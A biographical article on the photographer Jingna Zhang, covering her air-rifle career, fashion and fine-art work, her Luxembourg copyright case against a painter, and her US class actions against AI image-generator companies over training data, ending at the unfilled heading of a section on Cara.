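# Jingna Zhang: from fashion photographer to founder of the artist platform Cara

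## How did Jingna Zhang become a photographer?

Jingna Zhang, born in Beijing on 4 May 1988, is a Singaporean fashion and fine-art photographer. She also founded Cara, a platform where artists post their portfolios and follow one another's work, and which filters out pictures made with AI. She had been taking pictures for more than fifteen years when Cara opened in 2023. Many profiles print her name in Chinese order, as Zhang Jingna, and much of the online art world first knew her by her username, zemotion.

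Those pictures included editorial, commercial and fine-art photography. Editorial photographs are made for a magazine's own pages, such as a fashion story or a cover. Commercial photographs are commissioned by a brand or its advertising agency to sell something. Fine-art photographs are made as art in their own right, for exhibitions, prints or books. The kind depends on who orders the picture and what for, so the same photographer, model and dress can produce any of the three.

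A few computing terms also help explain Cara and Zhang's later court cases. Generative AI is software that produces new images, text or sound after learning patterns from large numbers of examples. These examples, such as captioned pictures, are its training data. Developers have often gathered them by scraping, which means collecting content from websites automatically and in bulk.

Most published information about Zhang's early years comes from Zhang herself, through interviews and through biographies that outlets have copied with small changes. Those changes account for most of the contradictions. Other people recorded her sports results at the time, so those don't rely on her account.

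### School and the rifle range

Zhang recalled in PetaPixel's *An Interview with Photographer Zhang Jingna* (2013) that she moved to Singapore at eight. She attended Haig Girls' School and then, from fourteen, Raffles Girls' School, where she took up the 10-metre air rifle. Nine months after starting, she broke a national record and joined the national team.

Zhang has said she spent six years on the team, and Coconuts' *China-born former national athlete disgusted by rising tide of xenophobia* gives the same figure. It must be rounded or include training before her selection. Zhang turned fourteen in May 2002. According to All About Photo's *Zhang Jingna*, an online biography with unusually exact dates, she left the team in January 2008, which allows at most five years and eight months.

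She won a gold and a bronze medal at different competitions a year apart, but sources report them inconsistently. Singapore Global Network's *5Qs with Zhang Jingna, Fashion and Fine Art Photographer* (2021) introduced her as a gold medallist without naming an event. The podcast host Christopher Nichols, in *Jingna Zhang*, credited her with a bronze at the Commonwealth Games. That bronze is dated to 2007 elsewhere, but she won neither medal that year.

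In March 2005, aged sixteen, Zhang won gold at the Commonwealth Shooting Federation Championships in Melbourne, an event for shooters only. On the opening day she scored 395 out of 400, her best at an international tournament until then, and took silver in the pairs with Vanessa Yong, one point ahead of the English pair. The Tiny Red Dot's blog post *Singapore Shooters win Silver in Melbourne* (2005) reported the result the next morning. Zhang won the individual title within days. SSRA's *Commonwealth Shooting Federation Championships* (2005), a results page kept by a Scottish shooting association, shows that she qualified with 396, two points behind Anjali Bhagwat of India, then outshot Bhagwat by 104.1 to 100.7 in the final and won by 1.4 points overall. This is very probably the gold medal that later profiles mention.

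Zhang won the bronze at the Commonwealth Games themselves, the multi-sport event that Melbourne hosted in March 2006. SSRA's *Commonwealth Games 2006* (2006) lists Zhang with 391 and Yong with 390 in the women's ten-metre air rifle pairs. Their total of 781 equalled Canada's, but Canada placed second and Singapore third. In the individual event, Zhang came ninth and missed the final, while Yong won another bronze. There were no Commonwealth Games in 2007, so the 2007 date is an error. The "J Zhang" who won a silver for Singapore in 2006 was Zhang Jin, who shot in the men's events. The Singapore National Olympic Council named Jingna Zhang its Sports Girl of the Year for 2006.

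Accounts of how Zhang left school also conflict. In some she dropped out of secondary school, in others she dropped out of a fashion course, and in one she only turned down junior college, the two-year route to A-levels. She left two schools, which explains most of the discrepancies. She left the first, Raffles Girls', at sixteen, according to All About Photo. She left the second, an art college, at nineteen, and the podcast biography for Artist Decoded's *204 jingna zhang research as a tool for growth* describes that departure.

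It is unclear whether Zhang completed her last year at Raffles, where pupils usually finish at about sixteen. She told Singapore Global Network about "dropping out of secondary school", which suggests that she did not.

### Learning without a photography course

She had left to study fashion design at LASALLE College of the Arts in Singapore. Zhang traced her interest in fashion to costumes: in her early teens she had played in a band that covered Japanese rock songs, and before that she had loved the Japanese animated series *Gundam Wing*. At art school she also became interested in *The Lady of Shalott*, a painting by John William Waterhouse, an English artist close in style to the Pre-Raphaelites, the Victorian painters of medieval and literary scenes. She still names two things when she describes the look of her pictures, anime and the Pre-Raphaelites.

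Zhang bought a camera in 2006, when she was eighteen. She told Singapore Global Network that she began by photographing her own designs for assignments. The introduction to Mochi Mag's *Fashion Photographer Zhang Jingna Takes Us Into Her World* also describes a class assignment as her start, but in the interview itself Zhang says she bought the camera because she wanted to try fashion and portrait photography. Both accounts can be true of a fashion student, though the second makes photography a more deliberate choice.

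A friend who designed clothes posed for both halves of that first session. In one, Zhang tried to copy a black-and-white beach shoot of the model Natalia Vodianova by the German fashion photographer Peter Lindbergh. In the other, she photographed pieces from the friend's graduate collection, grungy clothes inspired by Japanese street punk. Zhang admitted to Mochi Mag that she barely knew how to operate a camera. She liked the speed of making something and seeing it at once. Her only light was a hotlight (a lamp that stays on, unlike a flash) in her apartment, and in 2013 she told PetaPixel that she was still used to working with a single light.

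Zhang was studying fashion at LASALLE, so she had to learn photography elsewhere. She learned it partly on DeviantArt, a website where artists of every level post their work and comment on other people's, and became widely known there as zemotion. The site has many illustrators and painters, and they seem to have influenced her at least as much as photographers did. Apart from Lindbergh, the influences All About Photo lists are all painters or illustrators: Waterhouse, the Japanese fantasy illustrator Yoshitaka Amano, and Zdzisław Beksiński, a Polish painter of nightmarish landscapes.

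In numerous interviews, Zhang has also named her friend, the artist Kuang Hong, as one of the foundations of her artistic development. According to All About Photo, she had managed him since she was fifteen, three years before she owned a camera for fashion work. She went on to act as an agent for illustrators and for concept artists, who design the characters and places of a film or game before they are built. The clients included the video game maker LucasArts and Amazon Publishing. Zhang therefore knew the business side of other artists' work before she had much of a business of her own, which accounts of her move from athlete to photographer tend to leave out.

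Alli Sim, an editor at *Harper's Bazaar Singapore*, was the closest Zhang had to a photography teacher. Zhang's early shoots for the magazine were the first on which she didn't do everything alone. She met an editor to settle the concept, discussed how the pictures would be laid out on the page, and requested props and locations. Zhang told Singapore Global Network that these shoots taught her "a lot about structure and finesse". She learned to take care over details that nobody would notice individually but that changed the finished picture.

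This kind of training left a gap in Zhang's experience with lighting. A friend let her use his spacious studio and its range of professional Profoto lights almost for free, but she told Mochi Mag that she had been "perhaps lazy" about varying her setups. She had been shooting one editorial after another and stayed with what worked. She began to experiment much with light only in the two or three years before that interview, which she gave at 25, and by then the studio arrangement had changed. A photography course would probably have made her experiment sooner.

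### Working in Singapore, to 2011

According to All About Photo, Zhang left LASALLE in October 2007 and the rifle team in January 2008. Shorter biographies date both departures to 2008, which is reasonable because she went full time that year, and Shoot The Frame's *Photographer Profile* (2020) also counts her career from then. But in August 2013 Zhang told PetaPixel she had been working for almost seven years, which would include her student jobs from late 2006.

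In her first professional year, Zhang did 90 shoots, about one every four days. "I don't even know how that was possible," she told Mochi Mag. In some later years she felt burnt out and shot very little. Getting paid on time was among the hardest parts of turning a hobby into a job, since clients can easily default on a newcomer who can't make them pay.

According to Saatchi Art's *Jingna Zhang*, her editorial work began with a ten-page beauty spread in *Harper's Bazaar Singapore*. Beauty photography also suited skincare and cosmetics brands, and Pond's and Lancôme were among her early commercial clients. Her first major campaign was for Mercedes-Benz Taiwan. Canon also hired her, as did Wacom, which makes drawing tablets for digital artists. In April 2009, Wacom posted her image *Intuos4 Beauty*, named after one of its tablets, on its page on DeviantArt, the online art community she came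 from.

Profiles give different ages for this work. The camera retailer Adorama, quoted in PetaPixel's *An Inspiring Look at the Life and Work of Photographer Zhang Jingna* (2017), said she had worked for *Harper's Bazaar Singapore*, Mercedes-Benz and the Taiwan office of the advertising agency Ogilvy & Mather by the age of 20. Zhang and Saatchi Art have both given the age as 21, but for a longer list of clients that includes Lancôme and Pond's. Both accounts could be correct if she worked for the cosmetics brands a little later, in 2009 or early 2010. The Mercedes-Benz and Ogilvy jobs, both in Taiwan, may have been a single commission, since agencies commonly hire the photographer for a car maker's campaign.

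*Elle Singapore* became a regular client alongside *Harper's Bazaar*. By July 2012, Zhang's clients also included the pen maker Montblanc, the publisher Random House and Anchor Beer, according to Production Paradise's *toronto issue 357* (2012), a showcase for professional photographers. Zhang had gone to Seoul in 2011 to photograph the South Korean singer and actor Rain for Anchor.

Zhang showed her pictures outside magazines from the start. In 2008 she self-published her first photobook, *Something Beautiful*, and that September a solo exhibition of the same name opened at The Arts House in Singapore. A set of postcards followed in 2009. In April 2010 a fashion festival displayed 50 of her works along Orchard Road, Singapore's main shopping street. According to All About Photo, it was the country's first large street exhibition to feature fashion photography. It probably reached many people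 who would never have gone to a gallery.

A second gallery show, *Angel Dreams*, was held at the Japan Creative Centre in Singapore with support from the Japanese embassy. All About Photo places it directly after the Orchard Road display, but according to another account, Zhang announced it only in late 2010. The earlier timing is better supported, because the exhibition already had a website by 12 August 2010.

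*Angel Dreams* drew notice for its photographs of Sugizo, a guitarist in the Japanese rock bands Luna Sea and X Japan. Zhang, who had played Japanese rock covers in her early teens, photographed him several times in 2009 and 2010. She also covered Luna Sea's 2010 concert at the Tokyo Dome, part of the band's twentieth-anniversary tour. By then she had worked full-time for about three years. Sugizo later collected her pictures in a book about his life and put one from their first session in Japan on the cover.

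Zhang also won prizes early in her career. In 2007, about a year after her first shoot, she won Master Photographer of the Year in a Singapore print competition. The British Professional Photography Awards named her Overseas Fashion and Press Photographer of the Year in 2008. In 2009 she placed third in both advertising and fine art at the International Photography Awards. She also became the youngest Fellow of the Master Photographers Association in Britain that year, according to UponWalls' online biography, *JINGNA ZHANG*. *Elle* named her Photographer of the Year at its Singapore awards in 2011.

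These honours are not all independent. The Master Photographers Association, which made her a Fellow, had also published the results of the 2008 British awards, and *Elle Singapore* gave its prize to one of its own contributors. Her two placings in 2009 were more modest but came from a separate competition, and they covered both her client work and her personal work.

By her early twenties, Zhang wanted to test herself somewhere bigger. She had travelled to many countries with the rifle team but had mostly seen hotels and shooting ranges. She told Singapore Global Network that she wanted to go to "a major fashion capital", and in 2012 she moved to New York.

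## What did Zhang photograph and publish after leaving Singapore?

In an essay for Vogue Singapore, Zhang wrote that poor experiences with her first agent led her to stop working for almost a year after she moved to New York. For several years she spent her savings on personal projects. She told Singapore Global Network that people often said her work was "neither commercial enough nor fine art enough". She struggled to reconcile the work she needed to do with the work she wanted to do.

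Zhang's move from Singapore is usually dated to 2012. But Mochi Mag described her as having "just made the move" when she was 25, so in May 2013 or later. Either she arrived late in 2012 or the magazine used "just" loosely. In that interview, Zhang said that making it as a photographer would mean shooting for *Vogue* or a major international fashion campaign, and that she didn't feel she had made it yet. She did consider it a milestone to have appeared as a guest photographer on the television contest *Asia's Next Top Model* the year before.

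### Magazines and advertising

Saatchi Art lists *Vogue China*, *Vogue Japan* and *Harper's Bazaar China* among Zhang's editorial credits, and All About Photo adds the Canadian magazine *Flare*. Her biographies name the magazines but not the issues, so most of this work is hard to date. One exception is her July 2012 cover for *Harper's Bazaar Vietnam*, which PetaPixel reproduced with its interview the following year.

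Early mentions of *Vogue*, in 2013, referred to Photo Vogue, *Vogue Italia*'s online showcase, where the magazine's editors chose from pictures that photographers submitted. Being chosen was a mark of approval but not a commission. Through Photo Vogue, Zhang exhibited in Milan, first in "A Glimpse at Photo Vogue" at the Galleria Carla Sozzani in 2013 and then in a second Photo Vogue show at the Leica Gallery in 2015.

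Her commercial clients later included Sony, the hair-care brand TRESemmé and the esports organisation Team Liquid. Some client lists also include Penguin Random House, which may not have been a new client, since she had already worked for Random House by 2012, a year before it merged with Penguin. The same lists kept Mercedes-Benz and Lancôme, clients from her Singapore years, for over a decade, so it is hard to tell from them how much advertising she shot in America.

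Zhang's account suggests that paid work was uneven. She wrote in Vogue Singapore that top magazines tend to hire photographers they have used for decades, so newcomers build their portfolios at publications with little or no budget. Sometimes she did weeks of unpaid preparation before a magazine cancelled the shoot. Other times she finished the pictures, heard nothing, and learned much later that the magazine had dropped them without covering her expenses.

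### *Motherland Chronicles*

In 2013 Zhang began *Motherland Chronicles*, a personal fantasy project with Tobias Kwan, a concept artist at the game studio Ready at Dawn. Each week Zhang posted a photograph and Kwan posted a painting. She told Mochi Mag that the main aim was to make more personal work, which the schedule would force her to do, and that she could be as dramatic as she liked.

Interviews from that year differ on how much time she spent on the project. In August she told PetaPixel that she was working on it full-time. In November, Kotaku's *Where Fashion Meets Japanese Fantasy and StarCraft II* described it as a side project alongside her day job shooting advertisements and fashion. The August account fits better with her long break from paid work, and she may have returned to commissions by the autumn.

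The series drew on what she had loved as a child, which years of commercial jobs had crowded out. Kotaku named four Japanese artists as influences, Yoshitaka Amano, Jun Suemi, Toshiaki Kato and Ayami Kojima, and saw references to Clamp, a group of manga artists. In the caption to *Motherland Chronicles #19* (2013), a portrait called *Lily* that she posted on DeviantArt, Zhang wrote of her "neverending obsession with Amano". She also made a tribute to Amano with the Filipino cosplayer Alodia Gosiengfiao, who dresses as characters from games and anime.

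Amano's work has more in common with the Pre-Raphaelites' than it might seem. He has often drawn pale, solitary women in elaborate dress. Waterhouse, whose *Lady of Shalott* had caught Zhang's attention at art school, painted similar women, often in or beside water. Zhang photographed underwater for the series, which includes a *Self-Portrait in Water*.

Much of the painterly look came from preparation before the shoot. Zhang has called research and design for costume, make-up and hair vital parts of her process, and she relied on other people for them. The credits for *Lily* include a hairdresser, a make-up artist, and a DeviantArt member who supplied the headpiece and choker. Julia Escano, who profiled Zhang for Shoot The Frame, found the series much darker than the airy early work and admired its textures and props, but thought composition and lighting unified the pictures.

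In 2013 Zhang usually used a single Profoto flash, sometimes with a 53-inch octagonal softbox, a fabric-fronted box that spreads the light. A large light placed to one side makes shadows deepen gradually across a face, much as a window does in many painted portraits. She saved more complicated arrangements for editorial and commercial jobs. Until that year she had taken almost everything with a 70–200mm zoom lens, which lets a photographer stand well back from the sitter.

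She was also choosier with portraits and personal projects, taking 60 to 100 frames for one or two finished pictures. For a fashion story she kept about one frame in every 25 to 30, and for a beauty story one in 40 or 50, because tiny adjustments matter more in a close-up. She told PetaPixel that on a fashion shoot she moved on to the next outfit once she had what she needed, but for portraits and personal projects she tried several variations and picked the one that best told the story in a single image.

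Zhang adjusted colour in three rounds. She chose the pictures and made a first adjustment in Lightroom, Adobe's photo-sorting program, then left them alone for a day or more if the deadline allowed. Next she refined the colours and retouched the pictures in Photoshop. Finally, she went over the colours again to make them consistent.

The series seems to have fallen behind its weekly schedule. It had reached at least number 23, *Dive*, by mid-August 2013, but Shoot The Frame put the total at 42 images over two years. That profile is dated 2020, but it gives Zhang's age as 26, so Escano probably wrote it in 2014 or 2015. According to the project's own page, Motherland Chronicles, the weekly posts went on for over a year, which would make more than 52 images. Zhang and Kwan may have skipped some weeks, or the count of 42 may leave out some pictures.

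Zhang planned an art book of the series for summer 2014. It did not come out then, and there is no sign that it has since. Around 2017, her biography on UponWalls still described her as producing the book. The project's page later described the series as on hiatus, while a biography that All About Photo took from Zhang's website after she had started Cara called the series ongoing.

### Exhibitions and prizes

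Galleries showed Zhang's work more regularly than publishers did. Saatchi Art lists more than a dozen exhibitions between 2013 and 2021, in places including Berlin, New York and the Indian state of Goa. Her busiest year was 2015, when she had four exhibitions, including one at Tsinghua University's art and design academy in Beijing. All were group shows except *Pure*, a solo exhibition in 2017 at the culture centre in Hjo, a small Swedish town. It came seven years after her last solo gallery show in Singapore.

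Zhang won recognition for both her fine-art and fashion photography. In 2012 the International Photography Awards gave her honourable mentions for fine-art portraits, fine-art nudes and fashion advertising, around the time people in New York were telling her that she fitted neither category. In 2013 she was named Best Beauty/Glamour Photographer at the FRAMED Awards in Las Vegas and Young Photographer of the Year at the Mobius Awards. She received a Julia Margaret Cameron Award, for women photographers, in 2015 and a gold for portraiture at the Prix de la Photographie in Paris in 2017.

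The honour Zhang's biographies mention most often is her place in the arts section of *Forbes*' 30 Under 30 Asia list for 2018. The business magazine's list recognises young people's careers rather than particular pictures.

### Artists, StarCraft and software

Alongside photography, Zhang kept taking jobs that involved organising other people. Biographies list LucasArts and Amazon Publishing as clients from her years as an agent for concept artists and illustrators, but they differ on a third. The biography that the Port Washington Public Library in New York published for a 2021 exhibition lists Sony Music Japan, while the one on Artist Decoded lists Sony Online Entertainment, an American game company.

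There is slightly more evidence for Sony Music Japan. Kwan's client list includes both that company and Amazon Publishing, and Kwan made the cover art for *Dogma*, an album by the Japanese rock band the GazettE. If Zhang represented Kwan, this could be the job in question, though she may have dealt with both Sony companies.

From 2011 to 2013 she also owned and managed Infinity Seven, a semi-professional *StarCraft II* team that grew out of a clan she set up after she started playing the strategy game casually. The team disbanded in November 2013. Zhang told Kotaku that running it alongside her photography and *Motherland Chronicles* was stretching her too thin. Several biographies call her the only female founder of a North American *StarCraft II* team, but that claim seems to come from Zhang and would be hard to check.

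By about 2017 she had completed Stanford Ignite, Stanford University's innovation and entrepreneurship programme, in New York. She was also teaching artistic portrait photography at Learn Squared, an online school. She has given talks or mentored at the game company Square Enix in Japan and at several art colleges, so by then many of the people she dealt with worked in games and illustration rather than fashion.

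Her software experience is harder to measure. In August 2021 she told Singapore Global Network that she had worked on product design, UI and UX (the screens people use and how easy they are to use) for start-up projects and for open-source projects, whose code anyone can reuse or improve. She mentioned this work when asked about her hobbies and didn't name any of the projects. The work was evidently design, and she didn't claim to have written the code.

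### Leaving fashion

Zhang had decided to quit fashion at least once before she announced it publicly. Phuong My, a fashion designer and stylist her age, did a lot to keep her in it by urging her to shoot fashion in her own style and helping her find teams who liked it. The two met in the United States and first bonded over having dropped out of school. Later they were joint creative directors on campaigns for Phuong My's brand and on several covers for *Harper's Bazaar Vietnam*. A creative director decides the idea behind the pictures, so Zhang had more say than a hired photographer usually gets.

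Zhang eventually grew tired and decided to stop, but she agreed when Phuong My asked for one last *Harper's Bazaar Vietnam* cover, with the Canadian model Coco Rocha. After giving Zhang the planned shots, Rocha took hold of the huge gowns and moved in them without help from assistants or stylists. The fabric fell into shapes no one had arranged, which changed the compositions.

Zhang never published those extra pictures, which were too far from the original concept. But she told Singapore Global Network that the session made her reverse a decision for the first time in her life, and that she would leave the door to fashion "ajar just a little longer".

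That interview appeared in late August 2021. In early December, Zhang announced on Facebook and Instagram that she was leaving fashion photography. PetaPixel was among the outlets that reported the news, in *Photographer Quits Fashion, Cites Racism in the Western Market*. Her post described a portfolio review, where photographers show their work to editors. An editor from a prestigious magazine looked at her covers and said the style surely worked "back where you're from", but the perfect brows, black hair and red lips were wrong for the Western market.

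Zhang, who had black hair and red lips herself, took the remark as a rejection of her whole culture. It also reminded her of people in Singapore who had told her as a child to go back where she came from, according to Alex Baker's DIY Photography report, *Racism in Western fashion prompts photographer to quit*. Zhang admitted that she didn't remember the editor's exact words, and her version in Vogue Singapore differs slightly but has the same substance.

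The review had happened some years earlier, so it can't have been the immediate cause. Baker suspected that the decision was more complex than a response to one rejection, and that Zhang was using the editor as an example. Zhang's essay supports this. She wrote that people on some projects had told her not to be too Oriental, and that when she asked what they meant, they said they wanted no "Asian elements". The cancelled shoots and unpaid expenses gave her practical reasons to leave as well. She accepted that fashion had made great progress in diversifying who appeared in front of the camera, but she also wanted more diversity among the people who make the decisions.

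Zhang kept taking pictures for magazines. Baker reported that after the review she had expected never to work for a Western magazine, but that she had a cover on one three months after her announcement. *The Hollywood Reporter* used her portraits of the Malaysian actress Michelle Yeoh for *Michelle Yeoh Finally Loses Her Cool* (2022), a profile in its 16 March issue. Yeoh was about to appear in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, her first lead in a Hollywood cinema release.

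*Time* also published Zhang's work that May, when it put Yeoh on its list of the 100 most influential people. The Star covered the honour in *Michelle Yeoh named one of Time's 100 Most Influential People Of 2022* (2022). Both jobs were editorial, but their subject was an actress rather than clothes.

No magazine commission of similar prominence has been found for the period from 2023 to late 2026. The later biography on All About Photo calls Zhang a fine art photographer and art director, while earlier biographies called her a "fashion and fine art photographer". It also lists Cara, her portrait course, and a forthcoming photobook inspired by anime and manga.

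## What court cases has Zhang brought over copying and AI training?

About six months after announcing that she was leaving fashion photography, Zhang sued a painter in Luxembourg who had based a painting on one of her fashion photographs. She lost in 2022 and won on appeal in May 2024. By then she was also a plaintiff in two American lawsuits over AI training. She had joined other artists' suit against Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, and had filed one against Google with three cartoonists and illustrators. As of late 2026, neither judge had ruled on whether the companies broke the law.

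The Luxembourg dispute was simpler because anyone could compare the painting with the photograph. In the American cases, companies allegedly copied very many works while training their models. Nobody outside the companies could observe any such copying, and the artists' central claim doesn't require them to produce a generated picture that looks like one of theirs.

### The painting in Luxembourg

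Zhang took the photograph of the South Korean model Ji Hye Park in 2017 for a cover of *Harper's Bazaar Vietnam*. Park stands side-on with bare shoulders and a flower at her side, her hair up with some strands loose. According to Asia IP's *Singaporean photographer wins appeal in copyright case against artist from Luxembourg* (2024), the woman in Jeff Dieschburg's painting closely resembles Park and has the same pose, clothing, hairstyle and flower.

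Dieschburg, a student and oil painter, showed the work in 2022 at the art biennale in Strassen, a town just outside Luxembourg City. The work, *Turandot*, was a diptych, or two-panel painting, with the woman on the left panel. He was asking 6,500 euros for it, and won a 1,500-euro prize for a group of works that included it.

In May, fans in Luxembourg alerted Zhang, who accused Dieschburg of plagiarism in social media posts that went viral. He defended his use of the photograph as inspiration and as one part of a larger work. After a wave of hate and death threats, he turned down the prize money and withdrew the diptych from the exhibition. Zhang still sued him that June.

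She lost twice before the end of the year, first on 14 October in the chamber that hears urgent applications. The second loss, on 7 December, mattered more because the district court considered whether the photograph had any copyright to infringe. According to the judgment, quoted in Lëtzebuerger Journal's *Plagiarism or not, that is (no longer) the question here*, Zhang "does not describe any element" from which the court could identify her personal creative achievement. Without that, the court could not treat the picture as a photographic work under Luxembourg's copyright act of 2001, which left anyone free to paint from it, however closely.

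Zhang attributed the ruling to the court's view that "the model's pose in my photo is not unique", according to NextShark's *Singaporean photographer who claimed artist ‘ripped off’ her work loses plagiarism trial*. In Luxtoday's *The Dieschburg case. Too similar to consider plagiarism?*, she warned of a "dangerous precedent", because on that logic people could copy any portrait. She had a point about poses, since a photographer would struggle to find one that nobody had used before. But the quoted passage is less sweeping than her warning. The court found that she had not proved enough about this photograph, and another photographer could have proved more about a different one.

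The ruling was also in tension with European law. In a 2011 case about a portrait photograph, the EU's Court of Justice held that copyright protects a portrait if it reflects the photographer's own free and creative choices. Those can include the background, lighting, framing, angle and atmosphere as well as the pose, so a portrait with an ordinary pose can still be protected. Many lawyers seem to have expected Zhang to win. Poncin (2022) wrote in *Dieschburg v Zhang* that many of them considered the case all but settled before it was argued in court.

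Zhang called the verdict "absurd", according to Mynewsdesk's *Photographer Jingna Zhang finally won her two-year copyright battle*, and appealed. She travelled to Luxembourg for the appeal in February 2024. In May the appeal court recognised her rights in the photograph and found that Dieschburg had infringed them by using it without her consent. It ordered him to stop exhibiting *Turandot* or pay 1,000 euros a day, up to 100,000 euros, according to Resonate's *Photographer Jingna Zhang Wins Landmark Copyright Case Against Painter in Luxembourg* (2024).

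The two courts therefore differed more over the photograph than over the painting. To find an infringement, the appeal judges must have accepted that the photograph was original, which the district court had not found. It is less clear whether they applied a lower standard of originality or whether Zhang's lawyers described her choices better on appeal. Dieschburg's argument about a larger work evidently failed too, since the court found that the left panel infringed by itself.

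The ruling has little legal bearing on AI, although Resonate also noted that people had hailed it as a victory for artists in the age of AI. Dieschburg had made a recognisable version of one picture by hand, so the court had no reason to consider whether a company may copy photographs to train a model.

### Artists against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway

The first American case is *Andersen v. Stability AI*. The artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz filed it in a federal court in California on 13 January 2023 as a class action, a lawsuit that a few people bring on behalf of a larger group with the same complaint. They sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Midjourney, which runs a rival generator. They also sued DeviantArt, the site where Zhang had made her name, because it had added DreamUp, a generator that runs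 on Stable Diffusion.

On 30 October 2023, before Zhang joined the case, Judge William Orrick dismissed the claims against Midjourney and DeviantArt but let the artists rewrite them, as Crowell & Moring's *California Federal Court Trims Lawsuit Against Stability AI, Midjourney, and DeviantArt* (2023) explained. They had to specify, among other things, which copyrighted images they were suing over. Zhang joined with the amended complaint of 29 November 2023, which also added Runway, another AI company, as a defendant. By January 2026 the case had eight named plaintiffs: Andersen, Ortiz, Zhang, Grzegorz Rutkowski, Gregory Manchess, Gerald Brom, Julia Kaye and Adam Ellis.

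Most of the alleged copying involves datasets from LAION, a German non-profit that publishes enormous lists of links to captioned images. According to an October 2023 order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2023), the artists alleged that one such dataset was built by scraping mainly 100 websites, including DeviantArt. They also alleged that Stability had copied thousands and possibly millions of images from DeviantArt alone, without licences.

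In February 2024, all four companies asked Orrick to dismiss claims. Stability AI (2024) also asked him to remove the newly added plaintiffs, including Zhang, who had joined less than three months earlier.

Zhang remained a plaintiff. On 12 August 2024, Judge Orrick let the central copyright claims go ahead, along with trademark claims, according to Manatt's *Artists’ Amended Complaint Against Generative AI Companies Passes Key Hurdles* (2024). He dismissed a claim that the companies had stripped copyright information from the artists' works, because the artists had not alleged that the generators produced identical copies. At this stage a judge decides only whether the alleged facts would break the law if they were true, so the ruling mainly allowed the artists to look for evidence.

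Orrick also put off an important technical question, which is whether a trained model contains the artists' works in some form. The artists' argument that a company distributing the model is in effect distributing their works depends on the answer. JIPEL, a New York University law journal, noted that Orrick would return to the question at summary judgment, when a judge can decide issues on the evidence without a trial.

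The companies' main defence is fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without a licence. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work copied, how much of it was taken, and the effect on the market for the original. EU countries have lists of specific exceptions rather than a general rule, so Zhang did not face the same defence in Luxembourg. Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that represents Midjourney, wrote in *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* that the critical question is whether models promote new expression and serve a distinct purpose, or substitute for the works they were trained on. Zhang has sold pictures to magazines and brands, so she can plausibly argue substitution, but she would need evidence of lost sales or a damaged market.

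Three of the four companies recently made arguments in another case that they might also use against a photographer like Zhang. EVOX, which licenses car photographs, sued them separately over about 104,000 of its pictures. In October 2026, Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt replied that training was fair use and that the generated images copied only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). Copyright doesn't protect a style as such, so the copies made during training matter more to Zhang's case than any resemblance in the generated images.

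In January 2026, the plaintiffs asked to amend their complaint again, partly to add allegations that DeviantArt had used photographs Zhang had registered with the US Copyright Office. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Artist Plaintiffs seek leave to file 3rd amended complaint* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs as saying the evidence came from the defendants' own documents. Registration is generally required for statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of the exact loss.

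In the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026) filed that month, DeviantArt said it had no relevant LAION training data, though this wouldn't rule out that it had copied her pictures from somewhere else. The plaintiffs estimated that the class has millions of members, and asked for damages and for the copies to be destroyed or otherwise disposed of. The companies denied owing anything and argued that the case would raise too many individual questions for the court to treat the artists as one class.

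The same filing gives some idea of why the case has moved so slowly. Stability had handed over about 100 terabytes of training data in more than 260,000 files or other objects, and the artists complained that it had no index. Stability replied that it normally kept the data that way. The artists were also struggling to find a qualified machine-learning expert willing to testify.

Orrick has since postponed the main hearing twice at the artists' request, first from November 2026 to February 2027 and then, by an order of 28 September 2026, to 29 September 2027. At the hearing, he will consider summary judgment and whether to certify the class, which would allow the named artists to represent everyone else in it. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), he wrote that he did not expect to grant further delays. The trial date of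 5 April 2027 no longer stands, and he has not set a new one. Copyright claims remain against all four companies, and trademark claims remain only against Midjourney.

### The case against Google

Zhang was the first named plaintiff in the second American case, *Zhang v. Google*, which she filed with Andersen, Hope Larson and Jessica Fink on 26 April 2024 in the same federal court district. According to Ballard Spahr's (2024) summary of the complaint, they proposed to represent everyone in the United States who owned the US copyright in an image that Google had used to train its image generator, Imagen.

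The lawyers and the legal theory are partly the same as in *Andersen*. In *Google LLC and Alphabet Inc. Accused of Copyright Infringement*, the Joseph Saveri Law Firm alleges that Google copied the artists' images several times during training. The firm also contends that Imagen itself infringes because its weights, the numbers a model learns, are a transformed version of the artists' work.

The case expanded beyond image generation in November 2024, when the court merged it with a lawsuit that authors had brought against Google in July 2023. The *Consolidated Class Action Complaint*, filed that December, names Zhang as one of ten plaintiffs, and most of the new ones are writers. It accuses Google of copying millions of registered works for its generative AI. Summaries that describe *Zhang v. Google* as a separate case about Imagen are out of date.

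Judge Eumi Lee has narrowed the case twice. In April 2025 she struck out the proposed class because it was defined as people whose copyright Google had infringed. That made it a "fail-safe" class, meaning the court can't tell who belongs to it until it has decided who wins. Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, reported that she accepted defining the class by whose works Google had used for training instead.

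In September 2025 the judge dismissed Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the case, along with the claims over ten of the sixteen AI models. "Plaintiffs do not allege any facts regarding these models at all," she wrote, as quoted in Law360's *Artists Want Google To Produce AI Datasets In Copyright Suit*. The claims over the other six models, including Imagen, survived, so Zhang's original complaint remained largely intact.

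Google has put much of its effort into keeping the case from becoming a class action. At a hearing in February 2026, it argued that it had acquired the books and images legitimately (Miller, 2026, *Google licensing deals complicate certification of US AI-training case*). It holds licences for much of the content on its platforms, so the court might have to check work by work whether the owner had already given permission. The artists and writers replied that they were making a single claim about systematic copying, which a court could decide for everybody at once. Google's argument is probably stronger against a class of millions than against Zhang, because a licence from somebody else wouldn't cover her photographs.

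Lee paused the exchange of evidence just before that hearing and had still not decided on a class in October 2026. By then seven textbook authors had asked to join the case and lead a group of their own. PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors' bid* (2026) reported that Google opposed the request and again argued that ownership and licensing must be proved work by work. A hearing on the request is due on 6 January 2027. The pause also held up the timetable for summary judgment, so a decision on fair use must wait. If Lee refuses to certify a class, Zhang could still pursue her own claims against Google over her pictures, but the company would have far less money at stake.

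Zhang was still part of both class actions in August 2026. She was also raising money for Cara to take its own legal action against people who had scraped the platform, according to *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* (Nanda, 2026).

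## How did Zhang come to found Cara, and what has happened to it?

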